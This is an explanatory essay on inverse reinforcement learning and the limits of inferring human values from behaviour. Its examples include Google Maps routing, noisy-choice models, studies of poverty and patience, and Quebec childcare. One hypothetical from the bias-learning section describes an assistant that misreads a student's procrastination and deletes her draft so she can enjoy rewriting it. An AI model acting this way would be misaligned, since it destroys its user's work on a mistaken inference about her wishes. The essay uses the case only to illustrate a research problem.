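# Learning Values from Human Behaviour: The Limits Set by Bias, Inequality and Circumstance

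## How a reward function is learned from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that use records of what people did to infer what they want. These methods produce a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for those people want more. Engineers have used IRL to recommend routes, train robots and predict how people will move, and some researchers hope it can also teach machines human values without anyone having to write them down. But behaviour has many causes besides wanting. People choose from what they can afford and reach. They make mistakes, act on habit or prejudice, and sometimes settle for little because they have stopped expecting more. A reward function that fits their behaviour may therefore describe their circumstances rather than what they value or ought to value.

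### A map that learns from drivers

Drivers weigh travel time against hills, safety, scenery and road condition, but they almost never explain how. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how a team at Google tried to infer these trade-offs from the routes people drove. The team collected de-identified trips made with navigation running over two weeks and removed those with loops, poor GPS or unusual length, which left about 110 million routes for training and 10 million for testing. A program then searched for a number for each stretch of road, so that the routes with the highest totals would be the ones people had driven.

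The method worked fairly well. The team compared it with a hand-made rule that ranked routes by predicted travel time plus penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the rule's top route exactly matched the driver's on about 43% of car trips. The learned numbers raised this to just under 50%, a relative gain that the team puts at 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the gain was 24.1% in the cities where the team had data.

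One learned reward made up for an error in the map of Nottingham. The map data listed a stretch of road as private property because it has a gate, so any route through it carried a heavy penalty, even though the gate is never closed. Drivers went through anyway, and the program learned a large positive reward for the stretch, which cancelled the penalty. The reward helps predict which routes drivers take, but it would be wrong to read it as a fact about what they value. The team acknowledges that even after a lot of data cleaning, the system will learn some rewards that do not match users' real preferences.

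### Running reinforcement learning backwards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the program has to find good behaviour. It tries different actions, receives a number as the reward for each, and gradually settles on a policy with the highest total reward over the long run. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. *AI Ethics* (2017), an introductory essay, compares the process to training a puppy with rewards and occasional punishment. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with existing behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

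Rudolf Kálmán posed the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in 1964, for control systems, and economists later worked on it as "structural estimation". In AI the usual starting point is Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. Because a great many would, they proposed choosing one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin.

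*AI Ethics* gives two reasons for learning a reward function instead of copying behaviour directly. Nobody can demonstrate good behaviour in every possible situation, and the learner may have a different body from the demonstrator, such as wheels instead of legs. A learner that has inferred the demonstrator's goal can work out what to do in both cases. The Google team also had a practical reason. A score for each stretch of road can be used for any destination, whereas a copied policy would have to be learned separately for each one.

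The program starts with a guess at the reward for each stretch of road and works out which routes a driver with those rewards would take. It then compares these predicted trips with the real ones, raising the reward for roads that real drivers use more than predicted and lowering it for roads they use less. It repeats these steps until the predicted and real trips roughly match.

To work out the imaginary trips, the Google team had to make an assumption about the planner, the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, errors included. The team tried several planners. In one, drivers weigh every possible route to the destination. In another, they consider only the best route that follows each possible next turn. The best results came from a mixture, in which drivers weigh everything within ten steps and rely on the single best route after that. The team suspects that this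 is closer to how people think. That may be right, but quite different assumptions about how drivers think fitted the same trips almost equally well. In the team's largest models, the planners differed by less than half a percentage point in exact matches on car trips.

Whether the learned reward function has to be correct depends on what it is for. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between learning rewards to acquire an expert's skill and learning them because the rewards themselves are of interest. A wrong reward function can be harmless when the aim is skill. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance, measured by the expert's own unknown rewards, even though it may never recover those rewards. This result is more useful for building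 a robot that parks cars than for learning what people value, because success at the task is then no evidence that the learned values are right.

### The noisy-choice model

Nobody picks the better option every time. Researchers therefore assume that people choose better options more often, though not always, and they usually write the assumption like this:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × utility)

Utility here is how much the chooser values an option, including what they expect to follow from it. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities of all the options must add up to one. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what they value more. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and the larger β gets, the closer they come to always choosing the option they value most, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. The model is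 usually called Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in statistical mechanics.

If someone who repeatedly faces the same two options takes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, the odds of choosing A over B are 4 to 1. Under the formula, these odds equal exp(β × the difference in utility), so with β = 1 the difference is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The choices don't determine each utility separately, since adding ten to both would leave the odds unchanged.

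The record of choices does not determine β. If the analyst had assumed β = 2, the same choices would have given a reward difference of 0.69, and β = 0.5 would have given 2.77. A careful person with a mild preference for A can leave the same record as a careless person with a strong one. Pitis (2026) notes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choices in general determine only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so setting β to 1 is a convention.

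The exponential form has a justification beyond convenience. It rests partly on a condition that Duncan Luce stated in 1959, that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. If those odds depend only on the gap in value, and a better option always gets a higher probability, then with three or more options the exponential is the only formula that meets the condition. With only two options, any rising curve would satisfy Luce's condition. Economists and marketing researchers often use models in which the chooser maximises a utility with random error added. If the error in the difference follows a standard bell curve, the 80% in the example implies a gap in value of 0.84 instead of 1.39, so such figures can be interpreted only within the model that produced them.

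Luce's condition also fails when options resemble each other. Suppose a commuter takes the train four days in five and a red bus on the fifth, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. One would expect the commuter to keep taking the train 80% of the time and to split the rest between red and blue. But if the odds of train against red bus must stay at 4 to 1, and red and blue are equally good, the model predicts a train share of only two thirds. Worse, an analyst who fits the model to the commuter's actual choices after the repainting gets odds of 8 to 1 and a utility difference of 2.08, which wrongly implies that the train has become more attractive. Pitis recommends a known repair, which is to group similar options before applying the formula, though somebody still has to decide which options count as similar.

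Developers who train chatbots on human ratings use the same model. A rater compares two answers, and the preferred answer counts as the choice. Developers usually set β to one fixed number. As *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out, this means the model treats every departure from the rater's true reward as random noise, even when it comes from a consistent bias.

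### Revealed preference, and why behaviour is attractive evidence

Economists inferred preferences from choices long before anyone did so with neural networks. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. If a consumer buys one basket of goods when another was also available, say because it cost no more, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. Samuelson added a consistency test, which requires that a consumer who reveals a preference for one basket over another never reveals the opposite. Hendrik Houthakker extended the test to longer chains of choices, so that preferences may not run in a circle. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) sets out the theorem that made the theory usable on real data, which Sydney Afriat published in 1967. For any finite list of prices and purchases, a utility function that explains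 every purchase exists if and only if the list contains no contradictory circle of this kind.

The older theory fails if a consumer makes even one contradictory pair of purchases, and it ranks baskets of goods without measuring how much more the consumer wants one than another. The noisy-choice model not only allows contradictions but needs them, because it estimates the strength of a preference from how often the person chooses against it.

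Samuelson wanted to start afresh by defining preference in terms of choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that economists have mostly not followed him this far, and that Samuelson himself may have changed his mind. Most economists still treat a preference as a person's own judgement that one thing is better than another, and a choice as evidence of that judgement. IRL makes sense only on this second view, because if preference were simply choice, no choice could be noisy and the program would have nothing hidden to infer.

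One advantage of behaviour as evidence is that it is plentiful. Google got its hundred million routes from two weeks of ordinary driving. Surveys of people's values need so much human supervision that they stay small, and Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for learning from demonstrations instead in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method starts from a list of named values and learns from behaviour how heavily each person weighs them. So far they have tried it only in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

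People also give something up when they act on a choice. A driver who takes the long way round spends extra minutes, and a shopper who buys free-range eggs pays more. Ticking "very important" on a form requires no such sacrifice, and it is tempting to tick whatever sounds best.

The strongest attraction of learning what people want from their behaviour is probably political. Otherwise somebody has to decide it for them, usually an expert, an official or an engineer. The Google comparison gives a small example, in which engineers set penalties by hand according to what they thought drivers ought to dislike. The drivers' past behaviour was a better guide to where they would go, so a defender of learning from behaviour can fairly ask why anyone should trust the penalties over the drivers.

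People's behaviour doesn't show everything they value. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that most people would hate to find a scorpion in the bedroom but have never had occasion to show it. He thinks a machine could infer such values from other values people hold, for example by reasoning that someone who cares about their health doesn't want scorpions in the bedroom. That seems right for scorpions, provided the machine has the underlying values right.

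### Descriptive, normative and prescriptive models

A formula for choice can serve several purposes, and arguments about learned values go wrong when people confuse them. The standard terms come from *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), by the decision theorists Bell, Raiffa and Tversky. A descriptive model is an account of how people choose, judged by whether it fits their choices. A normative model is a standard for how one ought to choose, judged by whether the ideal is acceptable on reflection. A prescriptive model is advice for real people with limited time and patience, judged by whether it helps them decide better. Many writers use "prescriptive" for any claim about what ought to be, but in the narrower sense it means help in getting closer to a standard that has to come from somewhere else.

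Bell and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment by McNeil, Pauker and Tversky, in which patients, graduate students and physicians imagined having lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 10 die during it and 38 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have treatment B, none die during it and 26 are alive after five years. Among participants who saw these figures as numbers of survivors, 37% chose B, compared with 61% of those who saw them as numbers of deaths.

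A good descriptive model has to reproduce both percentages. By the usual normative standard, the choice should not change, because the two tables contain the same information. A prescriptive adviser might show the patient both tables and ask again. When the experimenters pointed out the inconsistency, most people were inclined to resolve it but were unsure which preference to change. The noisy-choice formula does not settle this. With β = 1 and the group treated as a single chooser, it gives A an advantage of 0.53 on one wording and B an advantage of 0.45 on the other.

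Luce offered that formula as a description of human choice. Pitis argues that artificial agents should follow it, which in the vocabulary of 1988 is a normative use. Engineers make a similar shift whenever they fit a reward function to behaviour and then build a machine to maximise it. The function begins as a description and becomes the machine's standard of success, often without anyone having argued for the change.

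*Judgment and decision making* (Fischhoff, 2010) defines normative analysis as identifying the best course of action given the decision maker's values. A person with cruel aims and a perfectly consistent plan for achieving them would meet this standard. Whether the aims are good is a different kind of normative question, which decision theory does not address.

### Four steps from a choice to a value

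Getting from a record of behaviour to a conclusion about what people should value takes four inferences. Each inference has its own assumptions, and any one of the four can fail while the others hold.

1. **From choice to preference.** A driver took the ring road, so she preferred it to the other roads open to her. The inference depends on what she believed and on what else she could have done. In an example of de Font-Reaulx's, a man called Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label.
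2. **From preference to the person's good.** She preferred the ring road, so the ring road was better for her. De Font-Reaulx raises the case of someone who smokes only out of a false belief that smoking does little harm. The preference is real enough, and it is still unclear whether a machine should help to satisfy it.
3. **From many people's preferences to what should count, and how much.** A company that pools millions of trips has in effect decided that each trip counts once, so that people who drive a lot count for more than people who seldom do. Someone who lives beside the ring road and owns no car does not appear in the data at all.
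4. **From all these facts to what people should value.** A complete record of what everyone prefers, and of what is good for each of them, would still be a set of facts about people as they are, and philosophers have long disputed whether facts of that kind can settle an "ought".

Not every project needs to infer preferences from choices and then welfare from preferences. A routing service that wants to suggest the road a driver would have taken anyway can rely on prediction and hardly needs to mention preferences. According to Econlib, an online economics library, Samuelson's goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off, which involves both steps. The philosopher Hausman defends much of what economists do with preferences but objects to both steps, because he rejects the definitions of preference as choice and of welfare as the satisfaction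 of preferences.

Stuart Russell, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues summarise his principles, wants machines to maximise the realisation of human preferences and to learn those preferences from human behaviour. Such a machine would serve many people, so it also needs a way to weigh them against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the views behind such proposals "preferentist" and think that most work on aligning AI with human values shares them. They object, among other things, that the rational choice theory behind these views does not address which preferences are acceptable. *AI Ethics* goes further than Russell's proposal, with the hope that a robot could learn moral norms by watching people and inferring their goals. It acknowledges that observation cannot be the only way to learn these norms, because people do not always do what is right.

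## Choices that reflect the available options

A choice is evidence of a preference only in relation to what else the person could have done. Suppose that all the workers in a town have the same tastes but only 30% have a car, and that 70% of those drive to work, so that 21% of all workers drive. Under the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, a program that assumes everyone could have driven estimates the utility of driving relative to the alternative as ln(0.21/0.79), about −1.32. Counting only the workers who have a car gives ln(0.7/0.3), about +0.85. The program therefore concludes that workers tend to prefer the alternative when they actually tend to prefer driving.

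More data from towns like this one would make the estimate of −1.32 more precise but would not correct it. A test on new commuters would not expose the mistake either, since the program predicts that 21% will drive and 21% do. The prediction fails only when the options change. If the town gave every worker a car, 70% would drive, but the program would still predict 21%. With these tastes, the learned sign stays wrong until about 71% of workers have cars, because drivers are in the minority below that level.

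The error becomes serious when a planner treats the learned numbers as people's values and concludes that people without cars take the bus because they like it better.

### Getting the list of options wrong

The noisy-choice formula compares the chosen option with the others on a list that the analyst must supply. In a 2017 essay, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a program assumes people can take an action that is unavailable to them, it may conclude that they strongly value not taking it. A program makes a similar mistake when it overlooks what people don't know. In one example, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes the person knew this will infer that they wanted a walk, not a drink. The Nottingham gate was the reverse case, because the map treated an open road as closed.

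Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and her co-authors then measured how much such mistakes matter. A simulated person chose a route across a grid with patches of lava, and a simulated robot inferred from the route how much the person minded lava and long walks. The robot had a wrong list of the routes the person could have taken. This often did no harm, because the typical mistake was too small to change what the robot did next. They also proved that the mistakes cancel out on average if the person would pick the same route from the robot's list as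 from the correct one, and the robot's list is as likely to be the longer of the two as the shorter.

The robot did worst when its list omitted an option the person had and included better ones she lacked. Suppose she has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the one with slightly less. The robot's list leaves out the route she rejected and includes several short, safe ones that she could not take. Her choice is now the worst on the list, so the robot infers that she likes long routes through lava. In the simulations, this type of mistake reduced the robot's reward by about 2.06 units on average, though a few very large losses account for much of that. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's real options plus some better ones she lacked.

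Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should assume a longer list. That seems sensible when the best option was open to the person, because the extra options then did slightly more good than harm in the simulations. It is less reassuring for a worker who would drive if she had a car, because her best option is the missing one. The program in the town example went wrong by assuming the longer list. The simulations also drew the lists at random, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic, whereas poverty tends to remove the options people would have liked most.

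### Impatience in Mali

A lack of money can make poor people look impatient. Economists often measure patience by offering people a smaller sum now or a larger one later, and infer that those who choose the smaller sum care less about the future. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, examined this practice with 1,013 poor households in Bamako, Mali.

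In three consecutive weeks, the head of each household made a series of choices between 300 CFA francs (about 60 US cents) in a week's time and some amount between 50 and 400 francs today. On each visit, the surveyors picked one choice at random and paid it out. They came back every week, so the later payment was no more trouble to collect than the earlier one. They also recorded each household's earnings, spending and any mishaps, such as an illness, a theft or damage to the house. On average, people wanted about 4.7 francs next week for each franc they gave up today.

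Such answers measure patience directly only if people ignore the rest of their finances during the experiment, which economists call narrow bracketing. Dean and Sautmann drop this assumption. In their model, a household decides each week how much to spend and save, and the interest rate it effectively faces rises as its savings run down. A household that plans well spends until a franc today is worth as much to it as a franc plus interest next week. Its answers in the experiment then reveal this interest rate, however patient the household is.

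They illustrate this with a person who lives for two periods, receives an income of 3 in each, and can borrow or save at zero interest. Her utility from consuming an amount c is ln(c). She multiplies the second period's utility by a discount factor δ, which is 1 if she cares equally about both periods and lower if she is impatient. Her consumption in the two periods, c0 and c1, must add up to her total income of 6, and she chooses the amounts that maximise ln(c0) + δ × ln(c1).

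- With δ = 1, she consumes 3 in each period.
- With δ = 1/2, she borrows 1 and consumes 4 now and 2 later.

An extra unit of money is worth 1/c0 to her now and δ/c1 later. The number of later units she would demand for one unit today is the first of these divided by the second:

c1/(δ × c0)

For the patient person this is 3/(1 × 3) = 1, and for the impatient one it is 2/(1/2 × 4) = 1, so both take whichever payment is larger. The impatient person has already shifted spending from later to now, stopping when money now was worth no more to her than money later. Their choices in the experiment therefore don't distinguish them, although one cares about the future twice as much as the other.

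The opposite mistake is possible when people have no credit or savings. Suppose a perfectly patient person receives 2 now and 4 later and can neither borrow nor save. Her ratio is 4/(1 × 2) = 2, so she would give up two units later to have one today. An analyst who ignored her circumstances would conclude that her discount factor was 1/2. Like the worker without a car, she lacks an option, which in her case is credit.

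The model predicts that a household should look more patient after a windfall or when its savings rise, and less patient after a mishap. If people bracket narrowly, or can borrow and save freely at a fixed rate, none of these should matter. Dean and Sautmann compared each household with itself from week to week and found all three effects. The sharpest income effect came from money whose timing the household could hardly control, such as rent from tenants or the repayment of a loan. An extra $100 of this income lowered the number of francs demanded by about 0.41, while a mishap raised it by 0.26 to 0.28. These effects are modest, given that the median household earned $31 a week.

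Comparing each household with itself over time rules out the objection that impatient people simply end up poorer. The link between people's income and their answers was weakest for income they can control, such as wages. It should have been strongest there if people's patience had varied from week to week and changed both their answers and their finances. The researchers admit that the way they sorted income into controllable and uncontrollable was somewhat ad hoc. The average of 4.7 is hard to interpret because 238 people took the earlier payment every time, and some may have doubted that the surveyors would return. Such doubts would raise the average but would not by themselves explain why answers changed with a household's luck.

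### Before and after payday

A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that the amount of money at hand affects such choices. In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) surveyed 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less, randomly assigning them to answer shortly before or after payday. The before-payday group had a median bank balance about a third lower and had spent between 20% and 33% less in the previous week.

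In the first of the study's two rounds, about a thousand people divided $500 between an earlier payment and a later one that earned interest. The earlier payment was sometimes due that day and sometimes in four weeks. Making it immediate raised the amount people took early by $10.60 more among those waiting for payday than among those who had just been paid. This looks like present bias, an extra preference for whatever is available immediately.

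The same people also made choices about effort. They could fill in a short survey within five days or a 30-minute one within 35 days, and they faced a similar choice with both deadlines about three months later. Both groups were more inclined to put off the work when the short survey was due soon, which is a sign of present bias, but this bias was no stronger before payday than after. Being short of cash makes money today more valuable but doesn't make a survey harder to fill in, so it explains both results better than a general loss of self-control does. The two groups also performed similarly on tests of memory and attention and took similar risks.

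Carvalho and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because people may discount money and effort differently for other reasons. They found a clear payday effect among people without a credit card and a smaller, statistically insignificant one among people with a card, as we would expect if a shortage of cash were the cause. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant either. The experiment also covered only a few lean days that everyone knew would end, so it could miss ways in which someone who has been poor for twenty years is different.

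### Evidence that options are not the whole story

Dean and Sautmann count five earlier studies that found a link between people's finances and their measured patience, and three that did not (Meier and Sprenger; Chuang and Schechter; Giné and colleagues). Those three differ from the Mali study in whom they surveyed, how often, and what they asked. Finding no link also leaves unclear what the answers measure. People who ignore their outside finances when answering would show no link, and their answers would measure patience. People with ample savings would also show no link, because a bad week does not change what money is worth to them, but their answers would measure the interest rate.

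A laboratory experiment poses a more direct challenge. In *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates*, Haushofer and Fehr (2019) tested whether losing money makes people impatient even when their real options stay the same. They recruited 148 men in Zurich and gave half a high starting balance and half a low one. Everyone then earned more by counting zeros in tables. After about half an hour, half of the rich participants suddenly lost the equivalent of 13 Swiss francs, which left them with the same average balance as those who had been poor all along. Half of the poor participants gained the same amount.

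The men then chose between 30 francs in six or twelve months and a smaller sum the next day. Those who had lost money would accept about 16.40 francs the next day, while those who had been poor throughout wanted at least 19.40 or so. Low income without a loss made no detectable difference. Haushofer and Fehr conclude that a shortage of cash cannot explain the result, because all the gains and losses were earnings within the experiment. That seems right, since the two groups had the same balance and nobody was relying on the points for living expenses.

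The effect was only just statistically significant, and the sample was young men from a university's participant pool. Haushofer and Fehr found no sign that stress or a wish to win the money back caused it, but they could not rule out that a sudden loss makes the future seem riskier. If the result holds up, a learner that knew everyone's options perfectly could still mistake the after-effects of a sudden loss for a lasting preference. The result also complicates the Mali findings, because a household that has just paid for a sick child's treatment has less cash and has also just suffered a loss. This explanation is less likely to apply to the payday study, because people expect to have less money before payday than after it.

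### Mothers, jobs and the price of childcare

Sociologists have had a similar dispute over mothers who work part-time or not at all. Catherine Hakim's preference theory holds that women in a few rich countries now have a genuine choice between employment and family. Hakim credits contraception, equal-opportunity laws and the growth of office and part-time jobs, and cites only Britain and the Netherlands as countries where this change is complete. On this account, about 20% of women there put their careers first, about 20% put family first, and most want to combine the two. Hakim's surveys in Britain and Spain found that women's stated preferences strongly predicted whether they had jobs and how many children they had.

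If Hakim is right, a learner could infer British mothers' preferences almost directly from their employment records. But Susan McRae, who followed British mothers after their first child, argued in 2003 that one has to understand the constraints on different women as much as their preferences. Others object that the surveys do not establish the direction of causation, since having children may change what a woman says she prefers. Later tests gave mixed results. Rabušic and Chromková Manea found no important differences in fertility between Hakim's three groups in the Czech Republic. Vitali and colleagues looked at eleven European countries in 2009 and found support for the theory in two, Britain and Denmark. Britain is one of the two countries where Hakim thinks the choice is genuine, so a defender could see this result as some support for her view.

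A change in the price of childcare is a better test than another survey because it changes mothers' options without selecting mothers by their preferences. In 1997 Quebec began offering childcare at five dollars a day, first for four-year-olds and by 2000 for all younger children. Baker, Gruber and Milligan (2008), in *Universal Child Care, Maternal Labor Supply, and Family Well-Being*, compared families in Quebec with those in the rest of Canada before and after the change. The share of young children in care rose by about 14 percentage points relative to the other provinces. Employment among mothers in two-parent families rose by 7.7 points, or roughly 14.5% of its earlier level.

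Those figures imply an earlier employment rate of about 53%. Given the rise from 53% to just under 61%, a learner without data on the price of care would increase its estimate of the utility of having a job from about 0.12 to about 0.43, as if mothers had come to like work more. The simpler explanation is that many already wanted jobs but could not find or afford care. This explanation assumes that employment in Quebec would otherwise have changed as it did in the rest of Canada.

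The result does not refute Hakim, though. Even with very cheap childcare, a large minority of these mothers had no job. Some of them surely preferred not to work, and others may have faced obstacles that cheap childcare doesn't remove, such as a lack of jobs nearby or a relative to care for. The reform shows that price had been holding some mothers back, but we can't tell from it which of the others stayed at home by choice.

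### Putting the constraint into the model

An economist might reply that this problem is familiar and that the remedy is to model the constraint. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the branch of econometrics that does this and compares it with IRL. Its example is Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had barely changed, there was no record of how Danes behave when it is low. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danes want from their cars given the prices they face, then calculated what they would do at other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

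A learner that left out the tax would probably have concluded that Danes care little for new cars. The economists could avoid this mistake because the tax is public and they knew how it changed the price of every car. They still assume that people choose rationally with the future in mind. Their forecast is also hard to check, because of the same lack of past variation that made the method necessary.

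The same repair works in the invented town if somebody has recorded who owns a car. The analyst removes driving from the options of everyone without one and recovers the correct +0.85. In a real town, this figure would describe only the car owners. It would probably be too high for everyone else, because people who like driving are more likely to buy a car. Some people without a car could afford one but don't want it. Before fitting a model, the analyst has to decide whether not having a car limits a person's choices or results from one. The answer will differ between households, and the analyst can't get it from a log of journeys.

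### Inferring constraints from what people avoid

Some researchers try to infer the constraints from behaviour as well. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the reward function is known and predict how people with those rewards would behave. If many attractive routes cross a spot where nobody ever goes, the most likely explanation is that something prevents them. Their program finds the constraint that would rule out the largest share of the expected routes without ruling out any observed one, adds it to a list, and repeats until further constraints barely improve the fit.

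They tested the program on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The program correctly inferred that there was an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and added three bans where there was no obstacle.

Scobee and Sastry first recorded people crossing the same room without the obstacle, to learn where they would have liked to walk. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that methods of this kind generally require the rewards to be known because many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour. This makes the method difficult to apply to poverty, since nobody has a recording of how the town's workers would commute if they all had cars. Such a recording would also make the inference unnecessary.

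The method can also detect a constraint only if nobody breaks it. In the town, 21% of workers drive, so the program could never infer that driving is not an option for the rest. Poverty, prejudice and care duties close options to some people but not others, so the method will miss these limits.

Recent work relaxes some of these requirements. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that learns constraints from fewer demonstrations by gathering new ones, tested on simulated aircraft and a real robot arm. It also infers only constraints, not what the demonstrator wants. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer constraints and preferences together. In their simulation, some travellers like grass and others like rocks, and none can cross water. The researchers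 told the program to look for two kinds of traveller, and from 20 unlabelled routes it identified the two kinds, what each liked, and where the water was.

The program also marked several ordinary squares as forbidden because no traveller had happened to visit them. How often this happens depends on a threshold that the researchers set by hand. Shah and colleagues explain that if the threshold is too low, the program treats a passable square that travellers dislike as a wall. The car example shows the opposite error, in which an unavailable option is mistaken for a disliked one. The method can distinguish the two when people with different tastes all avoid something that at least some of them should have wanted, but it assumes that the same options are unavailable to everyone.

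### Changing the options

If the trouble comes from watching people in one set of circumstances, an obvious remedy is to watch them in several. A theorem in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited data from a single fixed environment leaves the reward completely open for anything that never happens there. If a worker never has a car, for example, her behaviour is compatible with any reward for driving. The data also leaves open certain adjustments that shift reward between earlier and later steps without affecting any choice.

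A lottery that handed out cars would show whether the winners prefer to drive. The payday study and the Quebec reform are real examples of this approach, and they are persuasive because something other than the person's own wishes changed the options. But even a large change may not be enough if the analyst does not know who had which options to begin with. Suppose that car ownership in the town doubles and the share of workers who drive rises from 21% to 42%. Ownership could have risen from 30% to 60% with 70% of owners driving, or from 42% to 84% with only half of owners driving. In the first case people clearly prefer driving, and in the second they are indifferent. To distinguish the two, the analyst has to know how many people own cars or keep extending ownership until everyone has one.

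Each change also provides evidence only about the options it alters. We can learn something from Quebec's cheap childcare about mothers whom the old price had kept at home, but not what they would do if employers offered shorter hours.

### Asking about options people do not have

Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, doubt that observed choices can reveal much about the preferences of a whole population. Even when a person is perfectly rational and well-informed, their choice shows only that they consider the chosen option at least as good as the others available, not how they rank everything else. Manski and Mullahy put more hope in stated-choice surveys, in which researchers describe hypothetical options and ask people to pick. The great advantage of these surveys is that the options "are not limited by what nature offers".

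Health economists depend on hypothetical choices because records of real behaviour cannot show how people trade length of life against quality. Nobody can buy a shorter life in perfect health. In the British survey that Manski and Mullahy analyse, 1,200 people each considered ten descriptions of poor health and made such trades, for example by comparing ten years with severe pain to fewer years in full health. Their answers give a value for each state of health, and Britain's health service uses such values when it decides which treatments to fund.

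A similar survey could ask the town's workers how they would travel if they had a car. Their answers would suggest whether they don't drive because they dislike it or because they have no car, though they might not act as they say they would. Manski and Mullahy warn that a survey usually gives people only part of the information they would have in real life. A worker who says she would drive may not have thought about parking or insurance. In 1999, Manski suggested asking people how likely they would be to choose each option, so that they can express this uncertainty instead of giving a firm answer.

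Even so, some questions may be too hard to answer. The British survey excluded 1,320 of its 12,000 answers because of doubts about their quality, and Manski and Mullahy note that people may have no well-defined preferences about very poor health. Somebody who has never had a car, a savings account or affordable childcare has to imagine a different life to say what she would do in it, and by the time she is asked, she may have stopped wanting what she could not have.

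## Choices that reflect error and habit

Even if a program has exact information about what a person could have done, it can misread her choices if she keeps making the same kind of mistake. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student probably underestimated the work, as people tend to. But a program that attributes every mistake to a weakness for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant built on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

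The noisy-choice formula is little help here because it treats every mistake as random, but people underestimate their work fairly consistently. The program needs a model of how the student errs before it can infer what the student wants. One might hope that it could learn both at once with enough data.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot separate a person's preferences from her biases using behavioural data alone. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, which includes her biases and turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π. A pair is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

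They assume the best case for the observer, in which it already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up. It would therefore learn nothing more by watching her for longer.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for any R, so a person's behaviour rules out no reward function.

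The planner in this proof looks contrived, but it is not the only source of trouble. Suppose a woman catches the bus when it rains and walks when it is dry. If the reward function R gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to the alternative, three quite different pairs of planner and reward function fit her behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Bus in rain | Walk in rain | Bus when dry | Walk when dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
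| Greedy: takes the action with the highest number | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest number | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Indifferent: does the same whatever the numbers are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, she gets what she wants every day. In the second, she wants to walk in the rain but always does the opposite of what she wants. In the third, she acts purely from habit: she would act this way whatever she wanted, and she wants nothing. A machine that tried to serve her would find her a bus on wet days if it believed the first row, make her walk if it believed the second, and have no reason to do anything if it believed the third.

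Watching her in the snow, or on a day when the bus is free, would not help, because one could extend each row to cover whatever she did. This makes the problem worse than that of missing options, where a lottery for cars could supply some of the missing evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person always chooses optimally, watching her in enough different environments removes most of the uncertainty about her rewards. When her planner is unknown, no number of environments is sure to be enough.

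### What the ignorance could cost

Regret measures how much worse a policy does than the best one available, judged by the true reward function:

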